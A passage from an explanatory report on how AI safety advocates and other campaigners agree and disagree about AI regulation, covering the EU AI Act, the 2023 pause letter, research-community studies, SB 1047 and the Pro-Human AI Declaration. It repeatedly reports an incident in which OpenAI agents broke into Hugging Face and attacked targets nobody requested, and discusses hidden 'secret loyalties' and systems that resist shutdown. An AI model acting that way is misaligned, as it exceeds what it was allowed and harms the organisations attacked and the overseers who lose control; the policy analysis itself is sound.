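| Part of the Act | When it applies | Main enforcers | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | February 2025, with an addition in December 2026 | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses, such as policing, hiring and benefits | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mostly national authorities | 3% |
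| General models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | 3% |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine would be $1.5 billion, the same amount as Anthropic's copyright settlement. The fine for a prohibited use could reach 7 percent, or $3.5 billion.

The middle row contains most of the checks that civil-rights groups want on systems that remain legal. These checks were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The duties on frontier developers, which matter most for alignment, are in force well before those on the police forces and employers that use AI.

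The European Commission can now evaluate an AI model and restrict access to it, as well as impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit started with few people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reports instead that the 30 or so companies were asked about safety and security. Mondaq's account is probably more accurate because it is more detailed and separates the two sets. A request does not mean a company has broken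 the law, and the Commission had not named any recipients by October.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

The EU's newest ban on a use of AI took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AI Now and Accountable Tech had both called for bans on sexual deepfakes in the United States.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may now sell, supply or use AI systems that generate non-consensual nudes in the EU. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Pressure on a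 few large distributors could make the apps much harder to find, although people who already have the software can keep using it in secret.

The ban does what its supporters wanted, and a company can comply without changing its plans for larger models. The developer of a general image model might have to add filters or remove some pictures from its training data, but neither measure would limit how capable the model could become at other tasks.

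### Face recognition and autonomous weapons

A ban on face recognition has even less effect on frontier training. Police systems usually rely on far smaller, specialised models, and a general model that can recognise faces can refuse to do so. The main connection with alignment is political, because a government that can track its opponents is harder to hold to account for how it uses advanced AI, as is a company that works for it.

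Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights and disarmament groups, has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution to continue talks on the subject, and three voted against. The talks were not yet treaty negotiations. The AI Act does not restrict these weapons because it excludes purely military systems.

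Anti-war groups and people worried about alignment both oppose autonomous weapons. Anti-war groups object to machines deciding whom to kill and to governments finding it easier to go to war. Many AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. People worried about alignment have an additional reason to object, because a misaligned model, or someone who has hacked it, can do far more damage if the model already controls weapons. A treaty against these weapons would also give governments practice in checking each other's military software, which they would need for a verified pause in AI development.

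Even so, a weapons ban would not limit the training of general models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a computer network. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the ban, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for a human command into one that doesn't.

### Would breaking up companies create more developers?

A smaller company has less money for lobbying and is easier for a government to regulate. But if a break-up leaves more companies competing to build frontier models, each has less time to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each can move faster by neglecting safety, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. They found that adding teams can increase the danger,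 especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

More developers also means more chances of an accident. If each developer independently had a 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 6 percent with three developers (1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup>) and about 18 percent with ten. The 2 percent is hypothetical, and the calculation probably exaggerates the difference, since ten companies sharing the same chips would each train smaller models than three could.

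The effect on AI development depends on which remedy the anti-monopoly groups win. Separating cloud companies from AI companies would not by itself add a developer, because Google's models would only change owners. It might slow scaling, since Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on cloud companies for much of their money and computing power. Guaranteeing new companies cheap access to computing power would probably speed scaling up.

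AI Now replied, through Accountable Tech, that structural changes would reduce the incentive to race. Myers West said they could mitigate "toxic dynamics in the AI arms race". This is plausible for a company that rushes out a product to protect its cloud business, but less convincing for independent developers that compete for customers, investors and the prestige of building the most capable model.

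### Competition law and an agreed pause

Competition law can also hinder efforts to limit AI capabilities. When rival companies agree to produce less or to delay a product, courts usually treat them as a cartel, and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price, refusing to consider the society's argument that the rule protected public safety. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree to limit their models' abilities could face the same objection.

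Anti-monopoly groups have good reasons to support these laws. The companies leading when a pause begins could use it to keep out newcomers while calling it a safety measure. A private agreement would also let the same companies judge when they were ready to resume.

Governments can avoid much of the conflict. A pause imposed by statute would need no private agreement, and companies that ask for a law or obey one are not forming a cartel. In the United States, the Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and the Defense Production Act protects some agreements that the government approves and supervises. Any of these would make officials responsible for the terms, which anti-monopoly groups should prefer to a deal between chief executives. Weingarten's demand for a pause with independent verification takes this form.

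### Open weights and public models

A developer that releases a model's open weights lets anyone download the model. Customers no longer depend on the company's prices or permission, and researchers can examine the model without asking for access. These are large benefits for people who fear concentrated power. But users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it or correct a fault in copies they already have. If a model were capable of the Hugging Face attack, anyone who downloaded it could run it without a sandbox.

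Openness may also spread power less widely than its supporters hope. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that a few companies would still control the computing power and data needed to build the largest models. The EU exempts developers that publish their weights from some documentation requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. Developers could also let researchers and auditors examine the weights in a secure facility, which would allow outside scrutiny without releasing copies.

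Apertus, which Swiss public universities released in 2025, has open weights and was built to respect websites' opt-outs, so it meets several demands from campaigns outside the AI safety movement. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the formula used earlier. That is below the EU threshold but six times MIRI's proposed compute cap, which makes no exception for models built by public universities.

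A publicly owned developer would have no shareholders to satisfy, but a government might still race against a rival country. Public oversight does not require public ownership, since inspectors can examine a private laboratory without the state running it.

The table applies the five questions to four of these demands.

| Question | Face-recognition ban | Autonomous weapons treaty | EU duties on general models | Separation of cloud and AI companies |
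|---|---|---|---|---|
| What harm does it target? | Surveillance and wrongful arrests | Killing without human judgement | Large-scale risks to safety and rights | Concentrated economic and political power |
| At what stage does it act? | Use | Weapons development and use | Mainly around release, with some duties during development | Ownership, at every stage |
| What does it limit? | Who may identify people, and where | Some military uses | Careless development, but not model size | Who may own and fund developers |
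| What would satisfy its backers? | An end to biometric surveillance in public | A binding treaty | Independent checks and enforcement | A market that no company dominates |
| Does it hold if the developer moves? | Yes, because it binds the user | Only among countries that join | Yes, for models offered in the EU | Partly, since foreign cloud companies could still own developers |

### Whether power has to come first

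Structural critics answer most of these hard cases by arguing that safety rules will stay weak as long as the companies subject to them are powerful enough to write them. AI Now has documented the industry's lobbying to exempt the developers of general models and leave responsibility with their customers. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how European governments postponed the hard questions about general models in 2022. Companies also control much of the expertise and information that regulators need. On this view, a government that wants safe AI should first reduce the companies' power, and safety rules negotiated before then will mostly protect the companies.

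The history of the AI Act partly supports this argument. Opponents of regulation nearly removed the duties on general models, but the duties survived without any company being broken up. Antitrust is also slow. The Google case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies, which did not break up the company. If Amodei is right that a more dangerous swarm of agents could arrive within a year, starting with break-ups will be too late. Governments can pursue both aims at once, and independent testing is a good first step because it reduces the companies' control over information.

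Some alignment advocates share the critics' fear of concentrated power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power in a country has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove that check. If alignment means only that a model does what its developer intends, better alignment makes this danger worse, because a company's chief executive could then have a workforce that never disobeys.

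Davidson and colleagues particularly fear "secret loyalties", hidden training that makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. They want outside auditors to check models for secret loyalties and want to prevent any small group from having sole access to the most capable systems. Auditors would need to inspect how a company trains its models, as they would when looking for misalignment. The independent testing that AI Now demands throughout development could give them that access.

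## Disagreement about what AI can do

People often support different demands because they disagree about the technology. Masley says they divide over whether AI is dangerous because it is very capable or because it is very stupid. The first group fears systems that could outthink the people in charge of them. The second fears that companies and governments will impose systems that don't work as promised, like the face recognition software that led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man.

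People who expect models to become dangerously powerful want to limit or inspect their training, while people who think companies oversell weak models want honest claims, proof that products work and a right to refuse them. To the second group, limits on training can look like advertising, because they treat the companies' claims about how powerful their models are as true. Critics of the industry often point out that AI enthusiasts and people who fear extinction both assume AI is or will be extremely capable. Masley agrees that the two groups share this assumption.

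Campaigners outside the AI safety movement disagree about how well AI works. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is competing with images good enough to sell, while a nurse or caseworker may object to software because it makes bad decisions.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Masley considers the paper the best example of the view that AI is dangerous because it is stupid. Gebru's job at Google ended in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. She says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

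The title refers to the paper's central claim, that a model trained only to predict text strings words together according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that words have both a form and a meaning, and that such a model learns only from the form. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text that a person wrote with some intention. Models did well on tests of language understanding, but other researchers had shown that they relied on accidental clues in the questions. Bender and colleagues concluded that effort going into larger models could have gone into systems that capture meaning.

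This objection and part of the paper's warning about errors both depend on models being weak. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Better translation would make such cases rarer.

Most of the paper's other objections to large models, such as pollution, do not depend on the models being weak. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that developing a single translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person causes in 57 years. Google researchers led by David Patterson later put the true figure at about 3.2 tonnes. The objection still holds, because a model's emissions depend on the electricity it uses and not on how capable it is. Bender and colleagues also asked who bears the damage, noting that people in the Maldives face rising seas while developers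 build few models for their language, Dhivehi.

Another reason is bias in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. A more capable model can learn the same prejudices and express them more persuasively. Fluency also helps people produce propaganda or extremist recruitment material. Larger models may also pose a greater privacy risk, because researchers had extracted personal information from them more easily than from small ones.

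"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came closest to proposing a limit on scaling when it advised developers to collect only as much text as they could document thoroughly within their budget. In 2021 that would have ruled out most of the web. Today the limit would be looser, because a rich company could pay for more documentation or have AI models write much of it. The paper also recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines before starting that its project has failed and works out why. Alignment advocates who want a safety case before training are asking for something similar.

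### The 2023 pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints a passage in which the signatories say laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

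More than 2,000 people signed the letter within days, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. It cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, but the four researchers who wrote that paper objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. A threshold in FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would resolve that ambiguity. Mitchell also objected to the letter's priorities, saying that ignoring harms already happening was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

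On 31 March, Gebru and her co-authors replied to the letter through her Distributed AI Research Institute. DAIR (2023) dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and said that such language inflates what automated systems can do. The reply listed three harms that the letter did not address: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. Gebru and her co-authors wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted artists, gig workers and migrants under automated surveillance to have a say.

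None of these demands would cap training. Yet two years earlier the same authors had urged the field to move away from ever larger models, and in the reply they still blamed the profit motive for the race to build them. They rejected a stop to larger models when its main justification was a danger they didn't think was real. Shulman had predicted three months earlier that such critics would do this.

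No leading developer paused in response to the letter. Musk, who had signed it, founded a competitor, xAI, the same year, which gave critics some reason to doubt his motives.

### Evidence from more capable models

The models that Bender and colleagues described learned only to predict text. Developers now also train models on tasks through reinforcement learning, so "stitching together" word sequences no longer adequately describes how the models are built. Accidental clues don't explain the models' best results either. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

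The evidence from 2026 is more troubling because it comes from real events rather than exams. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell was working when she criticised the letter. Masley also cites a US government order for Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Fable and Mythos, because of their cybersecurity capabilities. He thinks the paper's original criticisms no longer seem to fit current models and that its authors keep adding qualifications to save their theory. Masley is not neutral, but he is right that the general belief that models are weak has become very hard to defend.

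Two narrower beliefs are still defensible. Bender and colleagues may be right that models do not understand language the way people do. But this gives little reassurance about safety, because a system can break into a company's servers whether or not it understands language that way. Companies also still sell some products that don't do what they are meant to do. A benefits office should not trust a chatbot to decide eligibility just because a related model is good at mathematics.

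An AI system can be both capable and unreliable. The agents in July were skilled enough to break in, but they also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. A critic who says AI is oversold could call this behaviour a product fault, and an alignment advocate could call it misalignment.

Masley suspects that exaggerated beliefs about AI's use of water and electricity help the older view persist, because people who think using a chatbot is shamefully wasteful are reluctant to admit that it can do much.

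### The distraction argument

Even someone who accepts that AI is becoming powerful may object to talk of extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. It has three premises:

1. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes them away from people whom AI is harming now.
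3. AI companies gain from this, because the talk makes their products seem powerful and turns regulators towards the future.

If all three hold, people who care about present harms have reason to oppose such talk as well as ignore it.

The best direct evidence concerns public attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI catastrophe, present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or AI's benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophe headlines increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. Participants in every group were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

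This evidence counts against the second premise as a claim about what individuals worry about. It hardly tests the first, because people answering a survey can report more worry about one risk without reporting less about another. A researcher could test for a trade-off by asking people to divide a fixed sum between the two risks. The experiments also measured answers soon after people read some headlines, whereas critics are concerned about years of news coverage. Hoes herself was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

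An attention experiment also can't show what happens to funding or lawmaking. Legislatures have limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two grants. To find out whether fear of extinction diverts money, a researcher would need to know what funders would otherwise have supported. A donor who gives to prevent catastrophes might have chosen pandemics rather than research on biased hiring software, in which case the ethics researchers lost nothing. A government research agency with one budget for AI is more likely to have to choose between research on extinction risk and research on ethics.

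The EU postponed its checks on high-risk uses of AI but not the duties it places on frontier developers. This looks like displacement, but it is hard to be sure, because the EU's stated reason was that the technical standards for those checks were late.

In the United States, some officials and campaigners have used one worry about AI to strengthen another. Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI over harm to children, later also cited the Hugging Face attack. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this is the usual pattern. Such cases show that the concerns can support each other, though joint campaigns are easier to notice than cases where one concern displaces another, such as when a committee never holds a hearing.

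Extinction warnings may also mobilise too few people to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that these warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. Their evidence includes a test of messages on 1,063 people, and they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of them work for campaign organisations, so they know the subject well but also have an approach to promote.

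The third premise is partly true. A company seeking investment benefits when people believe its next model will transform the world. But the same belief leads to demands for pauses and outside approval, which companies have often resisted. Nor can anyone judge whether a warning is correct from the company's interest in it.

### Two research communities

Academics usually call work on bias, fairness and accountability "AI ethics" and work on alignment and catastrophic risk "AI safety". Two recent studies measured how far apart these communities are.

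Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and then mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. If authors in two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be around half.

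That number probably overstates the separation. About 51 percent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields in their papers. The published percentages for safety, for ethics and for the two combined exactly match a count with only two groups, so the researchers apparently left these people out or assigned each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors connecting the two fields. But when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so the dependence mostly reflects how scientists collaborate in general.

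Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. They used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to score how seriously each paper dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two fields.

The study classified 95.4 percent of the papers as not engaging with the other field. Only 59 papers tried to connect the two fields, and only 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. The hostility of 2023 is rare in formal research, though the study did not cover social media, where much of the quarrel takes place. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Some of them argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack.

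The researchers checked 272 of the model's classifications. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. It is hard to call a model weak when its reasons lead two specialists to revise their judgements, but those revisions also make the final agreement a poor independent check.

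For a separate comparison, one of the researchers sorted the papers by hand according to the risks and mitigations they discussed. The table lists the main subjects where the fields overlap.

| Shared subject | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that nobody can explain | Useful explanations for people affected by decisions | Understanding and controlling a model's internal workings |
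| Unreliable tests | Fair outcomes | Misuse, failures and uncontrollable capabilities |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, illegal content and accountability | Memorisation and effects on capability |
| Teaching systems human values | Whose values count | How to make a model learn and follow them |
| Attacks and misuse | Deepfakes and bypassed safeguards | Robustness against attackers |

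Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, examine the 163 papers that did not ignore the other field. It recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and mitigations. About 71 percent were endorsements, 26 percent were conditional endorsements, and just over 1 percent were objections. Nobody independently checked these labels, and researchers seldom write at length about measures they dislike. The strongest agreement was that developers need better evidence for their safety claims, a theme in about three-quarters of the papers from each field.

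Differences in training may separate the fields as much as differences in belief do. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers with technical backgrounds collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on studying people directly. A researcher who tests models with mathematics and one who interviews migrants about border software might rarely write a paper together, even if they agreed completely about what AI can do.

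### Supporting watermarks for different reasons

People can support the same measure while disagreeing about what AI can do, as happened in the 2023 dispute over the pause letter. Bender and colleagues had asked in 2021 whether developers could watermark the text their models generate. The pause letter recommended watermarking, and DAIR said this was one of the recommendations it agreed with.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary at each step, for example into two equal halves, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from the favoured half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. If there are *g* of them in a text of *n* words, the score is

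*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4).

A person writing without the key would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word text. If the detector finds 140, the score is about 5.7, and a score that high would occur by chance less than once in 100 million texts. Rewording the text can weaken the pattern, and anyone running an open-weights model can switch it off.

People can support watermarks on AI output without agreeing about how capable AI is. Someone who thinks models are weak might want watermarks because readers mistake meaningless text for the words of someone accountable, while someone who thinks models are powerful might want them because a capable system could flood public debate with persuasive propaganda. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it.

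Agreement on watermarking is easy partly because it places little burden on companies, unlike a compute cap. It also does little for alignment, since it does not change how models are trained and would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

The disagreement about capability could still return when lawmakers decide which models to cover. A small model is enough to write fake reviews or imitate a news site, so people worried about synthetic text need the rule to apply to small developers too. A rule that covered only frontier models would still give people who mainly feared powerful systems most of what they wanted, but it would miss much of the harm that "Stochastic Parrots" warns about.

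## Joint declarations, protests and laws

The people who wanted watermarks in 2023 never had to campaign together, but AI safety groups and outside campaigns have since backed the same bill, defended state laws against Congress and signed the same statements. Each side had to drop some of its demands to reach agreement.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks, and Economic Security California, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

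The bill covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have needed yearly outside audits. The bill was meant to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure.

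The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of such a disaster. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the bill did not cap model size, and its threshold was a hundred times the level at which MIRI would prohibit training.

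The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 that September, as did the National Organization for Women. More than 120 actors, directors and musicians sent him their own letter. The bill did not cover digital replicas or payment for training data, and the union backed separate bills on replicas, which Newsom signed the same month. Shulman had expected movements to put their effort into remedies for their own complaints, so the union's support for SB 1047 counts somewhat against his prediction. However, writing a letter took the union little effort, and the bill would not have limited scaling.

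Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it applied only to the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in sensitive uses. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that kept incident reports and whistleblower protections and required large developers to publish their safety plans. It dropped the outside audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

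### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, child-safety groups and AI safety groups.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to defend a Tennessee law that protects musicians' voices from AI imitation. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state rules on online harm, while AI safety groups wanted California and New York to be free to regulate frontier developers.

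The Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, offered Blackburn a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children and on performers' voices and appearance. She accepted but soon withdrew her support after child-safety groups and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The compromise offered two groups exceptions for laws on their own issues but would still have blocked state laws on frontier models. Their refusal can be explained more simply than by the solidarity Ellen hoped for. The exceptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and opponents thought companies would use those words to attack the laws anyway.

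This alliance was also easier to hold together than one that had to write a law, because its members only had to agree that states should be allowed to act. Trump tried another way to block state AI laws in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The first people to sign included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

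The statement's short introduction listed concerns including lost jobs, lost freedom and dignity, risks to national security and human extinction. People could therefore sign without agreeing on which danger was most serious. The statement kept the AI safety movement's main demand and asked for nothing on behalf of workers, artists or children. Outside campaigns that wanted their own demands in a joint text needed a longer document.

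### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026 to agree on a joint declaration. Guests included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. They did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had invited people who spoke to Nguyen, and had held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan.

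The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs work on the future at the Future of Life Institute, said that companies' views came to dominate other conferences because of their size and money. The institute's conference page lists many people from the campaigns described earlier, including Megan Garcia, whose son died after becoming attached to a chatbot; Katja Grace, who wrote the 2022 essay on slowing AI down; and the heads of MIRI and PauseAI US. It also lists staff of the American Civil Liberties Union and the conservative Heritage Foundation, although neither organisation is on the later list of signatories.

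Much of the negotiation happened before the meeting. NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* describes several drafting sessions involving the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the Progressive Democrats of America. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, helped with the draft but could not travel to New Orleans.

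Nguyen reports that even the least popular position won approval from 94 percent of attendees. That is remarkable for such a mixed group, but the institute had chosen the guests, and the drafters had had several chances to remove anything divisive.

### The declaration and its signatories

The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March. By late November, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed it. The number of organisations exaggerates its support, since many are very small businesses and more than a dozen names appear twice on the published list.

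The range of signatories is more impressive than the number. The organizations include the AFT, SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies (a conservative research group), and the Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. The individuals include Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and Meredith Whittaker, who had argued that open models would leave power with a few companies. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, a separate body, signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not.

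AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34 principles in the declaration, but the published text has 33. The extra one probably comes from the draft on the conference page, which prints "Capability Honesty" twice.

The author sorted the 33 principles in the table by their wording, ignoring indirect effects. A principle belongs under "loss of control" if it applies only to AI systems that people might be unable to control, under "other harms" if it names a different harm, right or aim, and under "both" if its wording is general enough to cover either.

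| Theme | Loss of control | Both | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 4: superintelligence, off-switches, reckless designs, oversight of highly autonomous systems | 3: humanity in control, power to override AI, honesty about capabilities | 0 |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 0 | 2: no exemption from regulation, no irreversible loss of choices | 4: monopolies, shared prosperity, useful products, democratic decisions |
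| Protecting the human experience | 0 | 0 | 7: family and community, child protection, children's development, chatbot testing, labels, false identity, addiction |
| Human agency and liberty | 0 | 1: trustworthiness | 5: no AI personhood, liberty, personal data, mental privacy, dependence on AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 0 | 6: no liability shield, developer liability, criminal penalties, safety standards, no industry control of rules, explanation of failures | 1: duties in professions such as medicine |
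| Total | 4 | 12 | 17 |

Two of the 17 principles under "other harms" are hard to classify. The ban on AI personhood might also help people keep control, because an AI system with legal rights would be harder to shut down. Democratic decisions about AI's role in society could include a decision on superintelligence. Moving both principles to the middle column would change the totals to 4, 14 and 15.

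The four principles on loss of control are among the strictest. One repeats the October statement's prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Another would bar developers from designing systems to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

A third calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, but only those "where controllability is not obvious". Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have argued that its sandbox made control obvious enough to avoid this review.

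### What the declaration leaves undefined

Unlike the October statement's introduction, the declaration doesn't define superintelligence. It also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether public support would require a vote. The declaration would require all powerful systems to have an off-switch that works "promptly", but it doesn't specify how powerful a system must be or how quickly the switch must work.

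The ban on autonomous self-improvement is the least clear. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, told the New Orleans meeting that Claude could already write and improve its own code, according to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*. If that counts as autonomous self-improvement, the ban covers something companies already do, but if the term means improvement without any human involvement, the ban covers only something OpenAI says is not yet happening.

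The principles do not set a compute threshold or specify which government or agency would enforce the rules. The signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's PDF, but are not committed to the exact wording. Only the institute signed the preamble, which describes a race to replace people. Project Liberty Institute, which works on people's control over their data, added that the parts on liability and competition needed more detail.

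### What each side left out

The principles do not mention water, electricity, pollution or data centres. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network signed anyway, but Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth are not on the list of organisations. The principles also do not include a requirement that companies pay artists for training data. They would let people delete personal data from training sets, but many published books and pictures contain no personal data about their authors. The principles also omit discrimination and face recognition, and neither the AI Now Institute nor Gebru's research institute is on the list.

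The AFL-CIO Tech Institute filled some of these gaps in an added statement. It asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright and civil-rights protections, and a role for workers in AI research. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and stressed that the technology has limits. This differs from the preamble's warning that AI could replace people in most jobs. A union can still hold both views if it expects employers to replace skilled workers with worse software.

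The declaration's final text seems to omit part of what participants had agreed on. Joe Allen, formerly of Bannon's *War Room* programme, told Nguyen that participants soon agreed AI should not have sole control of lethal autonomous weapons. The text forbids designing AI to control weapons of mass destruction, which would leave out an armed drone that selects its own targets.

Alignment advocates also made concessions. The declaration does not call for a compute cap, a treaty, chip inspections or technical research on what goals models pursue. It contains a broad public commitment to human control, which advocates can use to persuade politicians, but the commitment is too vague for a company to clearly violate.

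The declaration supports part of Ellen's view, since teachers, actors, churches and child-safety groups endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence alongside demands closer to their own work. But none of them had to choose between supporting the prohibition and accepting a good offer on their own issue, and Shulman's argument is mostly about such choices.

### Religious and conservative campaigners

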